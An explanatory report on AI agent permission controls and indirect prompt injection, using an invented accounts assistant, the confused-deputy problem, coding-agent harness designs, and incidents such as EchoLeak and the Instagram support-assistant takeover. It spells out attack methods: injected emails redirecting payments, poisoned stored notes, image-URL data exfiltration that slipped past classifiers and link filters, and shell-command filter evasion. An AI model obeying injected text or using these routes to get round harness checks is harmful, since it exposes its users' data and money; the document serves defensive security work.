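# Whether permission controls on AI agents stop attacks through content the agents may read

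## How an agent's permissions work and how content it reads can attack it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. The tools are programs such as a mail client, a database query, a web browser or a command line. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs the tool calls, applies the permissions and returns the results. It includes the permission gate, which allows a tool call, refuses it, or refers it for approval.

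Agents read a lot of untrusted content, which is anything that someone other than the agent's user or operator could have written. An attacker who can place something in that content can attack the agent without a password or access to the model. The permission gate is the obvious place to contain such an attacker, and how well it does so depends on what it checks and what can happen without passing through it.

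One invented example is an AI accounts assistant at a trading company. It reads incoming emails, PDF invoices, supplier websites and the company's supplier ledger. It may send email, change supplier records and prepare payments. Outsiders can write the emails, invoices and websites, but they cannot write to the ledger.

### The path of one tool call

Suppose a clerk asks the assistant to deal with the morning's mail, and one message says that a supplier has a new bank account. The operator has already given the model a list of tools and the arguments each one takes. The model first outputs a structured request, called a tool call, that names the mail-reading tool and identifies a message. Nothing has happened outside the model yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, explains that the model makes the request, the developer's code runs the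 operation, and the result goes back into the conversation.

The harness extracts the tool's name and arguments from the request and submits them to the gate. If the gate allows the call, the harness fetches the email and adds its text to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation, including the original instructions, back to the model, which may then call another tool, such as the one that changes a supplier's record. The loop runs until the model stops calling tools. An email fetched in the first round is therefore normally still part of the model's input when the model requests a payment in the tenth.

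*Agentao* (2026), a design for a harness, treats the gate as a function with four inputs: the tool, the arguments, the harness's current state and the policy. The gate either lets the call run, asks somebody for confirmation, or refuses. Products differ in the types of rule their policies contain. The origin of an argument, such as the email a bank account number was copied from, can affect the decision only if the harness records that origin in its state.

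Permission controls should cover reading as well as writing, because attacks of this kind enter through what the agent reads. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, includes in its definition of a tool invocation any request from the model that makes an outside system read or transmit information. It treats both low-risk reads and high-consequence writes as matters for authorisation.

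A gate must also be able to stop a call before the tool runs. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, require this of any harness that is to enforce permissions, so a hook that only observes tool calls is not enough. Papers disagree about whether particular products meet this requirement. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists a callback in LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, among the hooks that hold a tool call until a policy decision comes back. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the framework's public code and concluded that a callback's return value does not block the call. An operator who relies on such a hook should test it by having it refuse a harmless call and checking whether the tool still runs.

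Some tool calls never reach the operator's gate. Anthropic runs certain tools, including web search and web fetching, on its own servers, and the operator's application usually receives details of a call only after the tool has finished. The operator can choose whether to enable the tool, but a gate in the operator's own harness can't block one search and allow the next.

When a tool call is refused, the model receives the refusal as text in place of a result and may well continue working. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, a person who refuses a call can attach a comment, which the model receives as the reason before it continues. In the main conversation, a refusal without a comment ends the turn. An attack can continue after a refused call because the text that prompted the call is still in the conversation, and the model may next request another tool to do the same thing.

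### What the model receives and what the gate receives

The model receives the operator's instructions, the clerk's request and the supplier's email as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To mark the different parts, some programming interfaces give tool results their own role, while Claude's puts them in labelled blocks inside the messages that also carry the user's words, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. But these markers are also part of the input, and no mechanism forces the model to treat the marked text as data rather than instructions.

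In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with an attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and can sometimes get the database to run it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the user's text to the database engine separately so that the engine can never interpret it as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data; it predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can highlight which text is data or train the model to prioritise its instructions, but the underlying technology does not distinguish between data and instructions. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was.

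Models vary widely in how often they follow injected instructions. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models on injected text that presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models, which a company might choose for high-volume work, attempted the action at a mean rate of 0.603, and the 15 flagship models at 0.189. One flagship model never attempted it. These attempts were made in a test environment on a fixed benchmark, so even a score of zero doesn't show how a model would respond to an attacker who revises the text after each failure. Still, an operator who picks a cheap model for the accounts assistant is probably making it considerably more vulnerable to injected text.

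The gate receives only the name of a tool and its arguments, which is a major strength. *Before the Tool Call* points out that the policy check still runs whatever an email leads the model to request, because the check sits in the framework and takes no part in interpreting the model's output. Anthropic describes Claude Code's rules similarly: instructions in the prompt affect what the model tries to do, but not what the harness allows.

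This narrowness is also the gate's weakness, because a request to change a supplier's bank account looks the same whether the clerk or an attacker's email prompted it. If the rules permit the assistant to change supplier records, the gate allows the request in either case.

Mellafe Zuvic audited LangChain, its companion LangGraph, the LlamaIndex framework, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All of them let the developer limit which tools the model can call. By default, though, none of them checks the values that the model supplies against a policy before the tool runs. In a demonstration, Mellafe Zuvic used a fixed output in place of a misled model to request that a merchant's payouts be redirected to an attacker's account. LangChain's normal dispatch made the change on a mock back end. A gate that Mellafe Zuvic designed refused the identical call because the account was not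 on a list of verified accounts that the operator had written and the model could not alter.

Such a list would help the accounts assistant. It would also block payments to a supplier's genuine new account until somebody had verified it, which is the correct behaviour for payments but delays legitimate ones.

Anthropic has built a broader gate, in which a classifier, itself a language model, reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls to compare the action the agent requests with what the user asked for. The harness removes tool outputs first, so the classifier sees text from an attacker's email only if the agent has copied it into a tool call. However, the decision is again a model's judgement and can be wrong.

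### Misleading text and malformed files

An outsider can attack the accounts assistant with text that misleads the model, or with a file that exploits the program opening it. The two attacks need different defences, and a permission gate affects them very differently.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions for the model in content that the agent reads during its task. Greshake, Endres and colleagues first described this attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Prompt injection was already familiar, but researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an application that retrieves web pages or reads email takes in text from strangers, who can use that text to steer the application remotely.

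The researchers built a chat application on OpenAI's models of the time and gave it tools for searching, fetching web pages, reading and sending email, looking up an address book and storing notes. All the tools returned prepared content, so no real system was at risk. In one demonstration, an incoming email led the application to read the address book and forward the malicious message to the contacts in it. In another, the application saved part of the injected text in its notes. When the researchers reset the session and asked it to read the notes, the injection took effect again. Microsoft's Bing Chat, a live product, followed instructions that the researchers had hidden in the code of a web page. It also followed instructions on a page that its filters blocked when a user typed them into the chat. The attacks worked much less well on GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code,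 and they lost most of their effect inside larger programs.

The paper demonstrates attacks on models that are long out of date and gives no success rates, but the mechanism still works. An attacker could use it against the accounts assistant with only an email that presents a change of bank details as one more step in processing an invoice. The demonstration with the notes is also relevant. Although outsiders cannot write to the supplier ledger, a misled assistant could put an attacker's text there, and everyone would afterwards treat it as the company's own.

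A malformed file can exploit a flaw in the parser, the program that turns the bytes of a file such as a PDF invoice into text or structure the agent can use. An attacker can build the file so that the parser runs instructions of the attacker's choosing, with whatever access the parser's process has. This can happen before the model receives any of the invoice, in which case the model's resistance to injected text doesn't prevent the attack.

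The gate is hardly better able to stop this attack. It allowed a call to read an attachment, which is the assistant's job. The attacker's code then makes no tool calls and instead requests files and network connections directly from the operating system. A sandbox limits that code by using the operating system or a virtual machine to restrict what a process can read, write and contact. Engineers can fix this kind of flaw, which may not be true of prompt injection. David C groups the buffer overflow, a classic flaw in which oversized input spills into neighbouring memory, with the database attack: in both, engineers can enforce a separation between data and instructions, and some processors now help to do this in hardware.

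Even when no file is malformed, a harness can fail to control what a program does, because it checks the request to start the program but not the program's later actions. Anthropic warns that a rule in Claude Code forbidding writes to a directory covers the agent's file tools and recognised shell commands, but that a script the agent runs can still open files there itself. Bouras and colleagues give the example of a permitted test command, which loads and runs whatever code the project contains, including an attacker's.

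### The confused deputy

Security engineers faced the problem of misused permissions long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy recounted what he called a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. A user could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The company also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in SYSX, where the statistics file was. The billing file was in SYSX too. A user learned its name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing file, and the company lost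 its billing information.

Nothing in the story malfunctioned. The user had no right to access the billing file, but the compiler did, and the request was made under the compiler's authority. Hardy explained that the compiler "serves two masters", carries some authority from each, and cannot keep the two authorities apart. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks it.

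Ambient authority made the confusion possible. The compiler only had to name a file and an operation, and the system allowed the request if any of the compiler's permissions covered it. The compiler could not specify that it was writing one file on the user's authority and another on its own.

Hardy considered having the compiler check file names but rejected the idea because the directory contained other sensitive files, some users might have good reason to write there, and nobody wanted to revise the compiler whenever a new file appeared. Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use for each request, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with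 no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

The accounts assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It works with the company's authority over supplier records, but a stranger's email can supply the name of the record and the new account number. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies Hardy's phrase to agents. One master is the person who installed the agent, and the other is whatever outside content the agent last retrieved.

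The fix for the compiler does not work for an agent. The compiler's programmers knew which lines of code wrote statistics and which wrote the user's output, so they could mark the difference once the system gave them a way to express it. Nobody can mark up a model's reasoning like that. According to *Silent Egress* (2026), the ambiguity in Hardy's case was about which party the deputy was serving, while for an agent misled by a web page it is about what the agent's own user intended. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" for this reason, and advises designers to reduce the likelihood of attacks and the damage they do.

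*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, only for cases in which the genuine user asks for something beyond their own rights, such as an employee who gets an agent with access to the personnel database to list everyone's salary. The wider sense, which includes the stranger's email, is closer to Hardy's definition and is the one that matters for the accounts assistant.

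If the model cannot tell whose instructions to follow, the harness has to limit the permissions that an attack could misuse. Bouras and colleagues tested a version of this approach with coding agents, one of which delegated repairs to the others. They planted instructions in five places that agents read, including source files and the output of test programs. The injected action took effect in 3 of 75 runs when every agent held only the permissions for its own step. It took effect in at least 33 of 75 runs under each of three comparison arrangements, which relied on ambient authority or on one policy for all the agents. The agents completed 68 repairs with the per-step permissions, compared with 68 to 72 under the other arrangements.

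The researchers ran a small trial of a system they had built themselves, using five programming tasks. They acknowledge that an injection can still misuse any permission legitimately held by the agent that reads it. The poor result for the shared policies is more instructive. Those policies did set rules, but the agent that read the hostile text was often also allowed to carry out the instructions in it.

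Ambient authority also determines how much damage a malformed invoice can do. If the parser runs in a process that can reach the mailbox and the ledger, code that takes over the parser can reach them too.

Assessing the accounts assistant therefore starts with establishing what each permission rule decides, then tracing what injected content could do through permitted actions alone. The next steps are to confine the programs that open untrusted files, separate the reading of untrusted content from the ability to act, and make permission depend on where the data came from. Someone must then decide who approves the remaining actions, and test all these controls together against an attacker who adapts to them.

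## Establish what each permission rule decides

To judge a permission rule, an operator has to find out what information the decision uses, which program makes the decision, and what relevant information that program cannot access. For coding agents, much of this is visible in the source code. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the code of eleven such agents and compares, among other things, how each one decides what the model may do. The study did not include attacks, so it describes what the permission controls check but not how often they fail.

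Permission controls differ so much between products that an operator can learn very little from the word "permissions" alone. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has written rules, hooks, a second model that reviews risky commands, and a sandbox. Pi, an open-source agent, runs its built-in tools with all the permissions of the person who started it. The reason given in its documentation is that users could mistake a partial sandbox for a real security boundary.

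### Allow, ask and deny lists

The simplest rule names a tool and one of the gate's three decisions: allow, ask or deny. The harness enforces it by comparing the requested call with the rule's text. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, an organisation using Claude Code can distribute one set of rules to all its developers.

The order in which the harness checks the rules can change the result. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. Anthropic warns that a more specific rule gets no priority, so if an operator denies every command for a cloud service and then allows one harmless command, the harmless command stays blocked.

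OpenCode, another open-source agent, applies the last rule that matches. If an operator denies a dangerous command and then allows all commands further down the file, OpenCode would run the dangerous command, while Claude Code would still block it. Anyone who copies a policy from one product to another should therefore test the denials again.

An operator also needs to know what happens when no specific rule matches. By default, OpenCode allows everything inside the project folder. It prompts the user before touching files outside the folder, before reading files where programmers often keep passwords, and when the model appears to be stuck repeating a call. A newer permission engine in OpenCode denies by default.

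An ask rule can become a refusal when nobody is there to answer. In unattended runs, OpenCode refuses every call that matches an ask rule. Claude Code, according to Barbaste and colleagues, decides a call in up to three layers. The harness first runs hooks, which are programs set to run at fixed moments, such as just before a tool call. A classifier then judges the call, and the user decides any remaining calls in a dialog. A background agent has no dialog, so the harness refuses any call that would have needed one. Their account is based on a copy of the source code that circulated in March 2026, and Anthropic has changed the product considerably since then.

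A rule that denies or allows a whole tool applies to every call, whatever the reason for it. This makes a deny rule easy to reason about, but it also means that permission to change supplier records covers every supplier and every account number.

### Patterns over commands, paths and domains

Operators can narrow a rule to calls whose arguments fit a pattern. In Codex, a command rule lists the words a command must begin with, and it allows matching commands, requires approval for them or forbids them. The rule's author can add examples of commands that should and should not match, and Codex tests these when it loads the file. For example, a rule that allows the command for displaying a project's changes can include a test that it does not also allow the command for uploading them. These tests catch mistakes about which text a pattern matches, but they don't check what a matching command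 does when it runs.

Codex also has network rules, which specify a protocol and a host name. One example in the study permits encrypted web connections to any address under github.com. Such a rule doesn't restrict what the agent sends or who wrote the page it receives. Anyone can publish on GitHub, so a permitted address can still return an attacker's text.

Path rules check file names. The coding agent Mistral Vibe asks before it writes to files with sensitive names, even under a profile that otherwise approves writing. It approves a default set of read-only commands, such as those that list, print or search files. These commands put the contents of files into the model's input, which can include confidential information that a misled model might later send out.

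Some patterns come from a user's earlier approvals. When a user of OpenCode chooses to always allow a command, the harness stores the command's first words as a pattern. A table of about 130 entries, generated by a language model, sets how many words to keep. Approving one command that saves changes to a project's history therefore permits all commands of that type, with any arguments the model later supplies, even though the user has seen only one set.

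### Permission modes

A mode sets the decision for many tools at once. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has four modes. In plan mode, the model can call only read-only tools. In the default mode, the user must approve each call. In a third mode, file edits run without approval, but the user must still approve shell commands and other tools with side effects. In the last, named YOLO and intended for automated scripts, every call runs without approval. The harness makes the decision based on the type of tool and the current mode.

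Plan mode is useful protection while an agent explores unfamiliar material, but the agent still reads whatever an attacker has written there. The user must approve the plan before the agent leaves the mode. However, the mode doesn't check whether the plan came from the user's request or from text in a file, so injected text can shape a plan that the user approves.

Broad modes also create a new target, because an attacker who can change the mode no longer has to get past the individual rules. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, blocks twelve patterns of destructive commands, including wiping a disk, even in its approve-everything mode. It also reads the setting for that mode only once, at startup, so that injected content can't switch it on later.

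### Credential scopes

An agent usually reaches a mail service or a database with a credential, such as a token, that represents the company's authority. The scope of a credential is the set of operations that the service will perform for whoever presents it. Because the service enforces the scope, the scope still applies when a script or an exploited parser contacts the service without making a tool call, unlike any rule in the harness.

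OpenClaw, an agent that people reach through messaging channels, has separate scopes on its own gateway for reading, writing and administration, and the gateway checks which scope each method requires. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* recommends even narrower credentials, issued for a short time and a particular job. A token for summarising a customer's open support tickets, for example, should not allow a refund of that customer's last order.

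However narrow the scope, the service checks only whether the credential is valid and the operation is permitted. The agent has the same kind of ambient authority as Hardy's compiler, but with a smaller range.

A narrow token also achieves little if the agent can find a more powerful one. Before each command, Gemini CLI removes environment variables (named settings that programs inherit when they start) that appear to contain credentials. It checks their names for words such as "token" and "secret", and their values for the format of GitHub's tokens. Credentials in files the agent can read need separate protection.

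### Checks against the requesting user's own rights

A tool can also check the request against the rights of the person the agent is working for. Quarkslab, a security audit company, built a medical assistant with and without this check. A logged-in patient could chat with the assistant, which could call a tool that took a patient number and returned that patient's history.

In the unprotected version, the patient asked for someone else's history and received it. The researchers then added a sentence to the operator's instructions limiting the assistant to the logged-in patient's records, and the same request failed. Next they gave the assistant a web page with a hidden comment saying that another patient's history was needed for a medical study. The assistant retrieved that history despite the new instruction.

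The protected version put the restriction in the tool. It took the user's identity from the logged-in session, compared it with the patient number in the call, and refused if they differed. The researchers repeated the injection with the original, weaker instructions, and this time the tool refused. They also suggest a simpler design in which the tool takes no patient number and always returns the logged-in patient's record, so an attacker has no patient number to change.

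Quarkslab used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and does not say how many trials it ran. The experiment therefore does not measure how often instructions to a model fail, and a current model might well resist that web page. Repeated trials matter much less for the tool's result, because ordinary code that compares two identifiers gives the same result every time.

The best argument for access control is that a check outside the model doesn't depend on what the model believes. Injected text may convince the model that the user is a doctor or that the rules have changed, but the check uses neither belief and still refuses the same actions.

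The argument holds only if the model cannot supply the facts the check relies on or alter the check itself. Codex makes its own configuration folder read-only, even when the folder is inside an area where the agent may write. OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, has an analyser that instead relies on the agent to rate the risk of its own actions. An attacker who has misled the agent about an action may also have misled it about the risk. OpenHands can combine this rating with fixed rules and act on the most severe verdict, which is much safer than using the rating alone.

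### The takeover of Instagram accounts

In 2026, Meta confirmed that hackers had exploited its AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts, several of them prominent (NDTV, 2026, citing The Guardian). The assistant was part of a recovery service for people who had lost access to their accounts. The attack succeeded because a check on the person making the request was missing.

Straight Arrow News' *Obama’s White House Instagram account among thousands exposed in hack* describes a video of the attack. The attacker first used a VPN, which disguises where a connection comes from, to appear to be near the target. The attacker then asked the assistant to connect the target's account to an email address the attacker controlled. The assistant sent a verification code to that address, the attacker typed it into the chat, and a prompt to reset the password appeared.

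Neither of the procedure's apparent security checks tested who owned the account. The connection's location was easy to fake, and the code proved only that the attacker could read their own email.

Meta told the attorney general of Maine that the assistant had worked as intended and blamed a bug in a separate code path, according to the statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026). The system should have rejected any request whose address did not match the one on the account. Instead, it sent a password reset link to the unknown address. The attacker could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

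The attacks began around April 17, and Meta found the flaw on May 31. Meta put the number of accounts at 20,225. According to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026), Meta considers this an upper bound because the real owners may have made some of the requests. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* cites a New York Times report of about 34,000 affected users, roughly 20,000 of whom had their accounts compromised.

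The attackers typed their requests into the chat themselves, so this was not indirect prompt injection. The case is still relevant because the assistant could start a password reset and nothing reliably verified who was asking. Stack Overflow argues that companies have long relied on support workers to notice suspicious requests, and that they lose this protection when an agent replaces the worker. On this view, a more capable model would have handed over the same accounts, because it would still have been carrying out permitted operations.

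Meta's explanation suggests a more ordinary failure, in which a check that should have run did not. Under either account, the remedy is a comparison in code that the conversation cannot influence. Stack Overflow's version requires a session already authenticated as the account's owner. That would suit a logged-in user changing an email address, but someone who is locked out has no such session. Meta's planned repair suits recovery better because it compares the address in the request with the one already on the account before starting a reset.

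Checking the requester's rights would protect the accounts assistant less. The clerk is allowed to change supplier records, so the check would also pass a change that a stranger's email prompted in the clerk's session. Quarkslab's tool stopped the injection because the web page asked for another patient's history. If an attacker's instructions had led the model to request the logged-in patient's own history, the tool would have returned it, since that patient was entitled to see it. This kind of check stops people from exceeding their own rights but does not establish that they wanted the action.

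### Where a rule covers less than its wording suggests

Rules over shell commands are particularly easy to overestimate, because a command's name does not determine what it does. The same program can do different things depending on its arguments, its settings and the code it loads, as with the permitted test command that Bouras and colleagues described. Different commands can also have the same effect, and a control on one route may not cover another, according to a guide from the University of Vermont. For example, an operator who stops Claude Code's file tools from reading a payroll file still has to check whether a shell command can print it.

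A filter that searches the text of a command for forbidden words is a weak test. Before running the command, the shell removes quotation marks, fills in variables and can insert the output of other commands, so the command that runs may differ from the text the filter searched.

Some harnesses compensate for this. Hermes reverses several of these transformations before it compares a command with 47 dangerous patterns. It skips this check for commands that run in a container, an isolated environment, unless the container can reach folders on the host computer. OpenCode parses the command, works out which files certain commands would touch, and asks for approval if any are outside the project.

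These methods are better than a word search, but they still analyse the command and not the program it starts. Whoever writes a deny list also has to anticipate every dangerous form of a command. A short allow list leaves much less to anticipate, and a tool that accepts a supplier number and an amount leaves even less. The accounts assistant does not need a command line, so its operator should not provide one.

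The gate and the tool can also parse the same call separately and resolve an ambiguity in its arguments differently, as Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (2026). They propose parsing the call once, keeping only the fields in the tool's approved definition, and giving the tool that checked result instead of the original text. If the result crosses a network, the harness also has to protect it from alteration. In the researchers' tests, this design stopped all 7,412 crafted inputs and every attack they had built. Operators should ask vendors whether the tool receives the object that the gate checked or parses the model's output again.

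### Three rules for the accounts assistant

The operator of the accounts assistant might begin with a rule that the assistant may open messages and attachments only in the accounts mailbox. The mail service can enforce this through a credential that works only for that mailbox, so the limit also applies to code that bypasses the harness. The rule restricts which mailbox the assistant can reach but not what the messages contain, so it still allows the assistant to open a message with injected instructions or a malformed invoice.

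For the ledger, the operator could let the assistant change a supplier's bank details only when the clerk who started the task has the right to change that supplier's record. The ledger tool should enforce this rule, taking the clerk's identity from the logged-in session and ignoring any name in the conversation. A clerk who handles one group of suppliers could not then use the assistant to change another group's records. The rule does not decide whether the clerk wanted the change, or whether the new account number came from the supplier or from a thief.

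Payments need a stricter rule, with a list of verified accounts like the one in Mellafe Zuvic's gate. The assistant may prepare a payment only to an account on the list, and the harness refers every other payment to a member of staff. The payment tool looks up the account number and passes that same checked number to the bank. This prevents an email from directing money to an unlisted account, but it doesn't check whether the company owes the amount or has already paid the invoice.

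The payment rule also depends on where the operator keeps the list. If the payment tool treats the bank details in the ledger as verified, the assistant can add an attacker's account by making a change that the ledger rule permits. The operator has to keep the list somewhere the assistant cannot write to.

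## Trace what injected content could do with permitted actions alone

All three rules for the accounts assistant still permit actions that an attacker might want. The operator can find them by assuming the model will follow whatever an attacker writes, then comparing the rules with everything the assistant reads. A good model will ignore most such text, but an attacker can send a hundred emails and may need only one to work.

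### List the sources and the actions

The operator lists every source whose content can reach the model, noting who can write to it, and every action the agent can take, marking those that need a person's approval. The operator then pairs each source that outsiders can write to with each action, and asks what an attacker could achieve by choosing the action's arguments. If no control outside the model would stop that result, the attacker can achieve it with permitted actions alone.

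People who don't own a source can often write to it. Many companies restrict a browsing agent to approved domains, but an attacker can place instructions in any wiki page, comment field or third-party widget on those domains that accepts outside contributions, as Chen, Toyoda and colleagues point out in *IPI-proxy* (2026).

The list of actions has to include things that happen without a tool call. A chat window may load an image from an address in the model's answer, and an automated job may publish whatever the agent prints. Both can send data out of the company without passing through the permission gate.

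For actions that change something, SC Media's *After the identity fix* suggests asking whether the tool checks that the user requested the action, or only that the agent is authorized to take it. None of the accounts assistant's tools checks whether the clerk requested the action.

### Sources that are easily missed

Operators usually remember that emails and web pages can carry injected content, but are more likely to forget outsiders' text that arrives through the company's own systems. A database query returns a customer's name exactly as the customer typed it into a form. An error log may contain the text that caused the error, so a stranger can write to the log by submitting something that fails. On a public software project, anyone with an account can usually open an issue, and an agent that sorts the issues will read it.

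Even a standard product can let agents read content from many sources. Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets companies build their own agents. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* lists sources these agents read, including web chat, Teams messages, email inboxes, a programming interface, and forms in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for company sites. By default, web chat does not require a login.

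Stored memory needs its own entry because an attack saved there can continue after the session ends, as happened when the application built by Greshake and colleagues reread its notes. Instruction files also need an entry because coding agents automatically load them from the folder they start in and treat them as guidance, even if the user has never opened them.

The operator should also record who or what can start a task. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, has nine built-in tasks that begin when the user clicks. Manifold Security found that any other extension in the browser could fake the click and make the assistant read the user's email, documents and calendar (Constantin, *AI agent security*, 2026).

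### The nine pairs for the accounts assistant

The accounts assistant has three sources that outsiders can write to and three actions. That makes nine pairs of source and action, and an attacker has a use for each.

| Where the attacker writes | Result by sending email | Result by changing a supplier record | Result by preparing a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | The attacker receives details of other suppliers' contracts | A supplier's record shows the attacker's bank account | A supplier receives the same payment twice |
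| PDF invoice | The attacker receives copies of recent invoices | Payment notices go to the attacker's address | The company pays for goods that never arrived |
| Supplier website | Other suppliers receive a fraudulent message from the company's address | A supplier's record contains a false note | The company pays a late fee that it does not owe |

The examples within each column are interchangeable, because text from all three sources enters the same conversation. An attacker who can write only in an invoice can try for any result in the table.

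The operator's existing rules reduce the damage unevenly. None covers sending email, so an attacker could use the assistant to send out anything it can read in the mailbox or the ledger. The ledger rule prevents none of the changes in the table if the clerk may edit the record. The payment rule is the strongest of the three, since any wrong payment made without staff approval would at least go to a supplier the company knows.

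Suppose the operator stops the assistant from reading email and has the clerks upload invoices instead. This leaves six pairs of source and action. It closes the easiest route for a stranger, but an attacker can still reach every action by putting the same text in an invoice. Removing the permission to send email also leaves six pairs, and probably helps more, because no source can then lead the assistant to email the company's data to anyone. The clerks would have to send the replies themselves.

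A milder measure lets the assistant read email only from known suppliers. This keeps out strangers if the mail service detects forged sender addresses, but all nine pairs remain. A known supplier may be hostile, or a thief may have taken over an honest supplier's mailbox. The payment rule is also least effective against a hostile supplier, who already has a verified account.

### How a changed ledger entry becomes a source

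The ledger seems safe to leave out of the pairs, but a misled assistant can write an attacker's text into it.

Suppose a thief's email leads the assistant to add a note to a supplier's record, stating that staff have confirmed the supplier's new bank details by phone. The ledger rule permits this because the clerk may edit the record. A week later, the thief sends an invoice with a new account number, and another clerk asks the assistant to process it in a new conversation that doesn't include the first email. The assistant reads the note in the ledger and sees no sign that a stranger prompted it.

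The payment rule still sends the payment to a member of staff, who may well also check the ledger and find a record of a phone call that never took place.

The operator therefore has to go back to the inventory. If outsiders can reach an action that writes to a source, the operator should mark that source as open to outsiders and examine its pairs too, repeating this until there are no new sources to mark. For the accounts assistant, the ledger becomes a fourth open source, and the total rises to twelve pairs.

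This changes how much each possible restriction helps. If the assistant can no longer change supplier records, three of the original pairs disappear and outsiders can no longer get content into the ledger, which leaves six of the twelve pairs. If the operator removes only email as a source, nine pairs remain, because an invoice can still lead the assistant to change the ledger.

### Injections that researchers have found on the live web

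How often an agent meets injected instructions depends on what it reads. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) measured how many appear on public web pages. They searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of an October 2025 snapshot from the public web archive Common Crawl. They looked for 3,963 typical phrases, then reviewed the matches to exclude pages that merely discuss prompt injection. Including results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts.

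The Common Crawl results are a better guide to frequency than those from Censys and Shodan, which the researchers used specifically to find pages containing such phrases. Common Crawl contained 12,075 of the injections, on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Site operators had introduced 80.6 percent of these. People who post content such as job advertisements on someone else's platform accounted for 17.6 percent, and commenters and other users for 1.8 percent.

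Few of the people who wrote the injections seem to have wanted to steal anything. The researchers sorted the full set by objective and put some injections in more than one category. The largest category, with 8,894 injections, was meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce nonsense. The aim was to prevent the reuse of personal or copyrighted material in 4,093 cases, to expose automated visitors in 3,096, and to improve the reputation of a product, page or person in 1,521. Only 13 injections, on ten hosts, were meant to extract confidential data.

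About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, the information a server sends ahead of a page, and 87 percent of all injections were invisible to human visitors. An operator who checks a supplier's website by looking at it in a browser will therefore miss most of the injections an agent could receive.

The researchers also asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, presented in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 percent. The rate was highest, at 8 percent, for small models that received the page as plain text. In six runs the model recognised the injection and followed it anyway. Another 654 runs ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model, so resistance only partly explains the low overall rate.

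These results are weak evidence of how often an injection would lead an agent to misuse a tool, since the models only wrote summaries. The count of injections is a lower bound, because the researchers searched only for known phrases and could not see most pages behind a login.

Google scanned Common Crawl for prompt injections and found mostly pranks, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to keep AI systems away. The few injections aimed at stealing data were unsophisticated. But malicious injections increased by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Researchers at the security company Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

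An operator can reasonably conclude that a random web page is unlikely to contain a serious attack. That conclusion does not extend to the accounts mailbox, because neither scan covered it and a thief who wants this company's money can write to it directly.

### Leaks from Microsoft's assistants

Researchers have demonstrated several attacks on real products. In each case, it is worth asking which permission the agent exceeded, if any.

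EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. Aim Security found it in January 2025, and *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how it worked. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email. The instructions then led Copilot to put sensitive information into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker.

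Copilot stayed within its reading permissions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, it could reach only files the employee was entitled to see, although those files might contain confidential material. It also needed no permission to send anything, because the browser made the request while displaying the answer.

The attack also got past all of Microsoft's other defences. A classifier meant to detect injected instructions missed the email because the attacker had addressed the instructions to the human recipient. A filter meant to remove outside links did not recognise some ways of writing them. The browser loaded images only from a list of approved domains, which worked as configured but was too broad, because a Microsoft Teams service on one of those domains would fetch any outside address on request.

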